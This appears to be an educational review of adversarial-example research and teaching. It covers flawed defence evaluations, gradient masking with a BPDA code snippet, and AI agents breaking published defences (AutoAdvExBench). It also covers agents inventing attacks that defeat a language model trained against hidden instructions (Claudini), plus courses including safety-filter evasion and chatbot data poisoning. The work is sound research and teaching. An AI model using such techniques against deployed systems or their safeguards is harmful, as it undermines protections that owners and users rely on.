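Researchers kept making these mistakes after 2018. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen more published defences. By then it was standard to test a defence with an adaptive attack, meaning one designed for that defence. Researchers had tried to test all thirteen this way, but their attacks weren't thorough enough.

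More recently, researchers have tried removing perturbations with diffusion models, a type of image generator. Talluri cites 2025 work in which this method's apparent robustness collapsed once the attackers computed the gradients correctly and took enough random samples. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), adversarial training and randomised smoothing are still the defences that withstand adaptive attacks, but both have substantial drawbacks.

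### A rounding defence worked through

Hummel and colleagues tested a defence that rounds images to 16 grey levels. At ε = 0.15, it raised accuracy under PGD from 32.47% to 46.56%, but they had computed the perturbations without the rounding. The gain was between 14.08 and 14.60 points for each of five random starts, but repeating an attack doesn't adapt it to the defence.

Much of the gain may come from the choice of budget. Suppose the 16 levels are multiples of 1/15. Most pixels in a digit are black or white. If the attacker raises a black pixel to 0.15, the defence rounds it down to 2/15, or 0.133, which is like having a smaller budget. PGD accuracy without the defence was 75.14% at 0.10 and 32.47% at 0.15, and a straight line between those points gives about 47% at 0.133, almost exactly the accuracy with the defence. The match may be partly luck, since the real curve isn't straight.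 At a budget of 0.17, the same defence would help the attacker, because it would round 0.17 up to 0.2.

A student who puts the rounding inside the network and attacks the whole system may get an even more misleading result. The derivative of rounding is zero almost everywhere, so PyTorch returns an input gradient of zero and FGSM leaves every digit unchanged. Attacked accuracy then equals clean accuracy, which makes the defence seem perfect.

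Athalye and colleagues' method for such cases is to round in the forward pass and pretend in the backward pass that the rounding isn't there. In PyTorch this takes three lines:

```python
def rounded_scores(x):
    r = torch.round(x * 15) / 15
    return scores(x + (r - x).detach())
```

The network receives the rounded image `r`, because adding `r - x` to `x` gives `r`. But `detach` makes PyTorch treat `r - x` as a constant, so PyTorch computes the derivatives as if there were no rounding. The student then uses `rounded_scores` instead of `scores` in both the attack and the test.

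On ImageNet photographs, this method defeated both JPEG compression and rounding to fewer grey levels. It might do less damage to the Minot State defence at ε = 0.15, because the attacker still can't raise a black pixel above 0.133. Hummel and colleagues didn't run the adapted attack, so 46.56% is only an upper bound.

### Results that should not occur

Many flawed tests produce results that would be impossible if the attack were working properly. Carlini and colleagues recommend looking for them, and most of the checks need only a few extra runs:

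| Suspicious result | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| FGSM causes more errors than PGD | PGD searches the same budget with many more gradients |
| Accuracy rises when the budget grows | Every smaller perturbation is still allowed |
| Accuracy stays above zero with an unlimited budget | The attacker could replace the image with one from another class |
| A black-box attack does better than a white-box one | The white-box attacker could run the same attack |
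| Random noise fools the model where PGD fails | PGD has missed errors within its own budget |

A student can test the unlimited budget by running PGD with ε set to 1 on the 0 to 1 scale. FGSM is less suitable because its single large step can overshoot.

Students should also compare the attacks image by image. PGD may do better than FGSM on average and still fail on some images where FGSM succeeds. A few such cases are normal, but many suggest that PGD has the wrong step size or that the gradients are masked.

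For the noise check, Carlini and colleagues suggest taking about a hundred images and trying a few hundred thousand random perturbations on each. They also recommend a label-only attack, which masked gradients can't affect, and a transfer attack from a model as similar as possible to the defended one. Running both PGD and the basic iterative method adds little, because they are nearly the same attack.

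Some claims of robustness cannot be true, whichever attack was used to test them. The median L2 distance between an MNIST digit and the most similar image with a different label is less than 9, so no classifier can withstand changes larger than that on a typical digit.

Defences need further checks:

- The tester should assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. The defence may keep a secret only if it is easy to replace and impossible to work out from the model's answers, such as random numbers drawn afresh for each image.
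- If the defence uses randomness, the tester should fix it to one value and attack again. If the attack still fails, it probably has a bug.
- The tester should remove the part that is supposed to provide the protection and attack what is left. If that also seems robust, something else is blocking the attack.
- The test should include attacks that the defender didn't use in training, which would reveal catastrophic overfitting.

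Passing all these checks doesn't prove that a model is robust. Carlini and colleagues say that a useless defence could pass every item on their list, and that some of the best defences don't satisfy all of them.

Many researchers now run AutoAttack to meet these recommendations, as Torp and colleagues did, but AutoAttack isn't adapted to any particular defence. Talluri's toolkit checks for gradient masking before it runs the slower attacks. In a test on RobustBench models, 92% of the configurations it flagged had masked gradients. That figure doesn't account for masking the toolkit missed.

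### AI agents that re-test defences

Re-testing other people's defences is slow. Carlini and colleagues reported in 2019 that Athalye and colleagues had spent five times as long rebuilding defences as attacking them. Carlini's group also estimated that only one paper re-tested old defences for every ten that proposed new ones. A year later, Tramèr and colleagues wrote that adaptive attacks cannot be automated because each defence needs its own attack.

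Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, tested whether AI agents could do it anyway. They searched more than 600,000 papers and found 211 sufficiently different defences with public code. They got only 46 of these to run, mostly because of outdated software and missing instructions. Some papers had more than one defence or version of the code, so the benchmark has 51 real defences. It also has 24 simplified ones from a self-study course, with code written to be easy to read.

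The agent receives the defence's code and 1,000 images, and must write a program that attacks the images. The perturbation budget is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and 0.3 for MNIST. An attack succeeds if it cuts accuracy to less than half the clean accuracy. This is a fairly low bar, since a defence that falls from 90% to 44% counts as broken.

The results below come from both the first version of the paper, in March 2025, and the published version of *AutoAdvExBench*:

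| Agent | Course defences broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The first version also shows where the agents got stuck. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to complete four stages for each of the 51 real defences:

| Stage | Defences completed |
|---|---|
| Run the defended classifier on an image | 31 |
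| Get gradients from it | 22 |
| Make FGSM work | 13 |
| Make PGD work | 11 |

On 20 defences, the agent never got the classifier to run properly. None of the models tested in the first version broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, because they kept calling functions that the old version lacks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet never found a way around masked gradients. An agent's failure to break a defence is therefore poor evidence that the defence works. A success is much more informative, because anyone can check the attacked images. Success was also cheap, at between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence according to the first version, depending on the model.

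These models all date from mid-2025 or earlier, and agents have improved a great deal since, so current ones would probably break more of the real defences. In *Claudini* (2026), researchers had agents such as Claude Code invent and test new attacks on language models, starting from more than 30 existing methods. The best new attack succeeded every time against a model trained to resist hidden instructions in its input, compared with 82% for the best earlier automated method. *Claudini* argues that anyone proposing a defence should, at a minimum, test it this way.

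## How courses teach these attacks, and what students learn

Lessons on adversarial attacks now exist for every age from ten upwards. In some, pupils dress up in front of a camera, and in others students move a slider or write the attack themselves. There is little evidence of what they learn. Only one of the designs described here has test scores from before and after, and those scores come from a dozen people.

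### Children: fooling a classifier with props

*Breakable Machine*, by Hilke, Pope and colleagues, describes a browser game from the University of Eastern Finland that lets pupils aged 10 to 15 attack a classifier without mathematics. The teacher picks a label such as "doctor" or "astronaut", and the pupils try to make the classifier give them that label with high confidence. They put on glasses, change the lighting or hold things up to a phone camera, and watch the score. The classroom screen shows the best scores and the pictures that earned them, so pupils can copy and improve on each other's tricks.

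The teacher can also turn on a heat map, which marks the parts of the picture that contributed most to the label, and let pupils look through the training images. In one example, the classifier labels an empty drinking glass "astronaut" with high confidence, probably because the training images all show a helmet with a round glass visor.

This is a targeted black-box attack in which pupils do the searching. They keep a change that raises the score and drop one that doesn't, much as Square Attack does. But there is no perturbation budget, and everyone can see the changes. The true label can also be unclear. A child in a white shirt with a pen in the pocket looks a bit like a doctor, so the classifier's answer is not obviously a mistake. The glass is a better example because nobody would call it an astronaut.

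Hilke and colleagues contrast this kind of spoofing with attacks on pixels. The game can show pupils that a confident answer may be wrong and that classifiers rely on odd cues, but not the more surprising fact that a change too small to notice may be enough to cause an error. The researchers have not yet measured what pupils learn.

### Secondary school: gradients without calculus

Broll and Grover (2023), in *Beyond Black-Boxes*, describe a sequence of seven projects for secondary school students, who program by snapping blocks together on a screen. Adversarial examples come sixth, after this preparation:

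1. Students collect mouse movements from people and bots signing up to a mock website.
2. They play a game called Find the Minimum. The screen hides a curve, and each click shows an arrow at the curve's height, with its slope and the direction of the lowest point.
3. They summarise each mouse recording in a few numbers, such as its length and average speed.
4. They build a bot detector that gives each number a weight and combines the results.
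5. They train the weights by gradient descent, putting ready-made blocks of code into the right order.

Students then try to fool their own detector and attack images in AdversarialJS, a demonstration that runs in a web browser. They have already used slopes to train a model's weights, so the only new idea is to change the input instead. The course uses the arrows in place of derivatives.

In an earlier project, students train a decision tree, a chart of yes-or-no questions that they can read, to spot Twitter bots. They then follow its branches to find a change that would get a bot classified as human.

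The main point of the linear explanation is that thousands of tiny changes add up, but students can't see this in examples with only a few numbers. They have to learn it from the image demonstration, which doesn't show them the arithmetic.

The published evidence comes from six teachers in a pilot workshop, who rated the course 4.5 out of 5 for innovation. Their average comfort with AI topics rose from 2.7 to 3.7. Broll and Grover report no student results in the paper.

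### Universities: one lab in two versions

ADVANCE Labs' *Adversarial Attack on Cyberbully Detection Models Lab* has one version for computer science students and one for social science students. Despite the title, the classifier detects sexual images rather than bullying, and students try to make it label explicit pictures as safe.

The computer science students work in a notebook, a document that mixes instructions with code they can run. Most of the program is already written, and in eight tasks they replace the word "None" with the correct code. They write the FGSM formula and the PGD update, run both attacks at several values of ε and plot the accuracy. Students get no credit for code without an explanation.

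In the social science version, ADVANCE Labs hides the code. Students press a button, choose ε from a menu and watch the accuracy change under FGSM. They then discuss how the attack works and what could go wrong if people relied on such a classifier. They also say which of the "cherry-picked" values of ε they would choose, and why. Computer science students would benefit from that question too, but their handout only asks what they observed about FGSM and PGD.

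Both handouts wrongly describe targeted attacks as fooling the model "not to predict a specific label". The computer science handout also normalises the pixels without specifying which scale ε uses, so a student could produce a convincing curve without knowing the scale of its horizontal axis.

### Universities: attacks within a longer course

*Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Undergraduate Cybersecurity Education* (Heydari and Nyarko, 2026) presents a fifteen-week course for Morgan State University. In week 7, students simulate FGSM and PGD and experiment with adversarial training. They return to the attacks in a final project, where they can earn up to 10 of 50 points for implementing the attacks correctly, measuring their effect and attempting a defence.

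Teams submit a plan, worth 2% of the grade, that covers their attack settings, defences and method of reporting. If they submit it before running the attacks, they can't pick the ε that makes their results look best afterwards.

Most of the course's data are network records and malware, not photographs, so a limit on pixel changes is hard to adapt to them. A network record may contain counts and durations on different scales, and an unrestricted FGSM step could produce a record of traffic that can't exist.

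Heydari and Nyarko had not piloted the course when they published the design. They plan to use quizzes, project scores and surveys, including one that asks students to rate their confidence in generating FGSM and PGD examples. Confidence is a weak measure here because a student who leaves dropout on gets a wrong result but has no reason to feel less confident.

In an older design from Tennessee Tech, students have a different goal, which is to find the smallest ε at which FGSM still works. *Educational Machine Learning Modules for Undergraduates in Cybersecurity* (Simpson, Gupta and Abdelsalam, 2021) describes how students turn malware into greyscale pictures and train a classifier to recognise malware families before attacking it. The exercise focuses on how far an image is from being misclassified, rather than on whether an attack succeeds at one arbitrary ε. The perturbed picture is not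 a working program, so students learn about a weakness in the classifier without producing disguised malware. The modules had not yet been tested in classrooms when the paper was published.

### What each kind of tool reveals and hides

A teacher who wants students to understand the attack has to decide how much of it they should build. You, Tse and Zhao (2023), in *Panda or not Panda?*, chose to have them build none of it. Their browser tool, ADVEX, lets learners explore attacks that the software has computed in advance. The main formats compare as follows:

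| Format | Example | What learners see | What they don't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notebook with gaps | ADVANCE Labs, computer science version | The formula, its place in the program and the accuracy at each ε | Choices made in the supplied code, such as scaling |
| Notebook with hidden code | ADVANCE Labs, social science version | Accuracy changing with ε | The gradient and the program |
| Attack library | CleverHans | The attack's settings and results | The gradient step, the projection and the choice of image to return |
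| Browser demonstration | AdversarialJS, ADVEX | The image, the perturbation and the changed label | The code, and any setting the designer left out |

Using a library saves the most time. Simpson and colleagues planned to generate an entire attacked training set with CleverHans, and the Idaho assignment also allows a ready-made library. But CleverHans was one of the four libraries whose PGD returned the last image instead of the best one. Students are unlikely to notice such a flaw if they only call the function. If they write the loop themselves, they may well make the same mistake, but they can find and fix it.

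A browser demonstration is handy in a lecture because it needs no installation. A neural networks course at UMBC, a university in Maryland, links to AdversarialJS for this purpose. But learners may overgeneralise from a few pictures. You et al. criticise an earlier tool, Adversarial-Playground, for showing attacked MNIST digits next to the originals. The changes are so visible that learners may think they could spot any attacked image. Another tool, Bluff, shows which neurons an attack exploits, but only in one network.

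ADVEX avoids some of these problems by showing two classifiers side by side, with their accuracy on the whole CIFAR-10 test set. Each image is a dot on a map, and the dots move and change colour as the attack takes effect. Clicking a dot shows the original image, the perturbation and the classifier's confidence in each class. An animation goes through FGSM step by step. In the demonstration, learners can choose only four budgets: 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. The map also makes it hard to tell which images the classifier got wrong before the attack, which students need to know to calculate an attack success rate.

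### The ADVEX study

You and colleagues tested the tool on 12 people aged 21 to 31 from a local university. All knew some machine learning but little or nothing about adversarial attacks. The study took about an hour:

1. Participants answered nine questions, four on basic machine learning and five on material that ADVEX teaches.
2. They had five minutes for a tutorial and up to 30 minutes to explore FGSM on CIFAR-10. The ten people in the main analysis used ADVEX for 16 minutes on average.
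3. They rated the tool, then answered the same nine questions again, along with ten new ones on the taught material.

The researchers left two people out of the main analysis because they had got fewer than half of the basic questions right at the start. The average scores were:

| Questions | Ten people, before | Ten people, after | All twelve, before | All twelve, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taught by ADVEX | 50% | 93.33% | 51.67% | 90% |
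| Basic machine learning | 85% | 82.5% | 75% | 77.08% |

The rise from 50% to 93.33% is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.00011). Scores on the basic questions hardly changed, so the participants probably did not improve just by trying harder the second time.

Repeating questions is a weakness, since people may have looked out for the answers while using the tool. But it can't explain the whole gain. On average, the ten people missed one of the 15 taught questions in the final quiz. Even if every miss was on a new question, they would still have averaged 90% on the new ones. However, nobody had answered the new questions beforehand, so they may have been easier.

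The averages imply that the two excluded people improved less, from 60% to about 73% on the taught questions, a gain of 13 points compared with 43 for the others. You et al. conclude that ADVEX also works for people without a grounding in machine learning, but two people who gained much less are poor evidence for that.

The biggest gap is the lack of a control group. You and colleagues argue that earlier tools do too little for a fair comparison, and that ADVEX should supplement ordinary teaching, not replace it. But a control group could spend the same 16 minutes reading a good tutorial instead of using a rival tool. Its scores might improve just as much, because almost any clear explanation of the tested material should raise them.

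The participants also took the final quiz right after the session, so nobody knows how much they remembered a month later. They wrote no code, and the quiz doesn't show whether they could run an attack or recognise a faulty one. The researchers call for a larger sample and for tests with other attacks and datasets.

All 12 participants gave the tool at least 5 out of 7 for teaching them about adversarial attacks, and 11 gave it at least 5 for engagement. The other rated engagement 4 and wanted to write code.

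### A competition that measured interest

In a capture-the-flag exercise, players solve a security puzzle to reveal hidden text called the flag. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, tried two such puzzles on 15 students at Carnegie Mellon University, nearly all of whom had played before.

Both puzzles used text rather than perturbed images. In the first, players typed in training sentences until a text classifier was at least 80% confident on six test cases. In the second, they had to poison a bakery chatbot's training data so that it would misread orders for a certain cookie. Twelve students solved the first puzzle within its 15-minute limit, and nobody solved the second.

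Students were more positive in the survey afterward than in the one before about using these competitions to learn about machine learning, and slightly less enthusiastic about using them to learn about security. These are opinions and don't show what the students learned. In fact, 53% said that 15 minutes was enough for the second puzzle, although none of them had solved it.

Later papers can also make the evidence for a course sound stronger than it is. Heydari and Nyarko report measurable gains in student understanding from a related study by Broll and Grover's team. Kakkad and colleagues cite the same study but mention only positive responses from teachers.

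### When an AI writes the attack

On 4 June 2026, cybersecurity lecturers at George Washington University spent an afternoon session making adversarial images. AI in Cybersecurity Education's *Visual Adversarial Attacks* (2026) instructs them to use one of several tools "or vibe-code your own", which means describing a program to an AI that writes the code, and then to post an original image and its attacked version, with comments. The session was part of a six-week institute for 25 lecturers, described in AI in Cybersecurity Education's *Faculty Development Summer Institute 2026* (2026), so it shows what teachers are trying out but not yet what students do.

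A working FGSM program now gives a teacher weaker evidence that a student understands the formula, because an AI agent can write one from a sentence of instructions. Agents have already broken published defences. A pair of images is even weaker evidence, since it shows only one successful attack.

What remains is the student's judgement about the experiment. A teacher could ask students to:

- justify the norm and the budget for a new set of images
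- predict how the accuracy curve will change before running the attack
- show that the program passes basic checks, such as unchanged accuracy at ε = 0
- find a mistake that the teacher has planted in the code
- explain in person why an attack failed on a particular image

The same institute's *Security Classifier Lab Design Studio* (2026) includes a student lab with rules for using AI. Students may ask an agent to debug, explain code or suggest ideas, but they should do the reasoning and interpret the results themselves. The starter package includes a file that lists these limits for agents. The designers accept that students could easily get round the limits, because they want students to practise working within them. The rubric gives 10 of 100 points to the boundary for AI use and 30 to evaluation, trade-offs and limitations.

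### Ethical limits

In most of these courses, students attack a model that they trained or that the teacher supplied, rather than a system that other people use. For attacks on chatbots and similar software, AI in Cybersecurity Education's *AI Application Security Lab Design Studio* (2026) provides a deliberately weak study assistant built for the lab. Using a practice model also improves the experiment because students can repeat every measurement.

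Teachers need to handle the data as carefully as the model. *Breakable Machine* uses pictures of children, so the game shares them only with the teacher's device and deletes them when the session ends. Simpson and colleagues used malware samples that could no longer do harm and had students work in a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the real one.

Public data can still be unsuitable for teaching. ADVANCE Labs warns students about its explicit images, but the exercise doesn't need them. Students could learn the same formula using handwritten digits or photographs of churches, which would avoid exposing them to pornography and using the evasion of a safety filter as the example.

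The ADVANCE Labs handouts also don't say where students may use what they have learned. A course could add a short rule that students may attack only the supplied model or their own, and may not send attacked images to a public service without its owner's permission. Permission matters because perturbations that fool a practice model can also fool a real one.

Heydari and Nyarko go further and grade ethical reasoning. In week 8 of their course, students decide whether a company should use a phishing detector that raises more false alarms about messages from non-native English writers. The case doesn't involve adversarial attacks, but students have to identify who the detector's errors could harm, choose measurements to monitor and propose a way to appeal.

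### What a controlled study would need to show

A useful study would test whether students who run attacks learn more than students who spend the same time studying the subject another way. Researchers could randomly assign students to write FGSM and PGD in a notebook, use a browser tool, or read a worked explanation. They would need to give all three groups the same facts and the same amount of time.

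Someone who didn't design the lessons should write the test. It should use different but equally difficult questions before and after the lessons, with a follow-up test some weeks later. It should also include practical work. For example, students could receive a report of 90% accuracy under attack and have to find out that the gradients are zero. They could also attack an unfamiliar dataset and state the result with its norm, pixel scale and number of images. Graders shouldn't know which group a student was in.

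Such a study would need many more than 12 people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need roughly

16 / d²

students in each group. The before-and-after gain in the ADVEX study was about 2.5 standard deviations of the initial scores, but the difference between two reasonable ways of teaching the same thing is likely to be much smaller. For half a standard deviation, the formula gives 64 students per group, or 192 for all three. If researchers assign whole classes instead of individual students, they need more, because students in the same class share a teacher and tend to get similar results.
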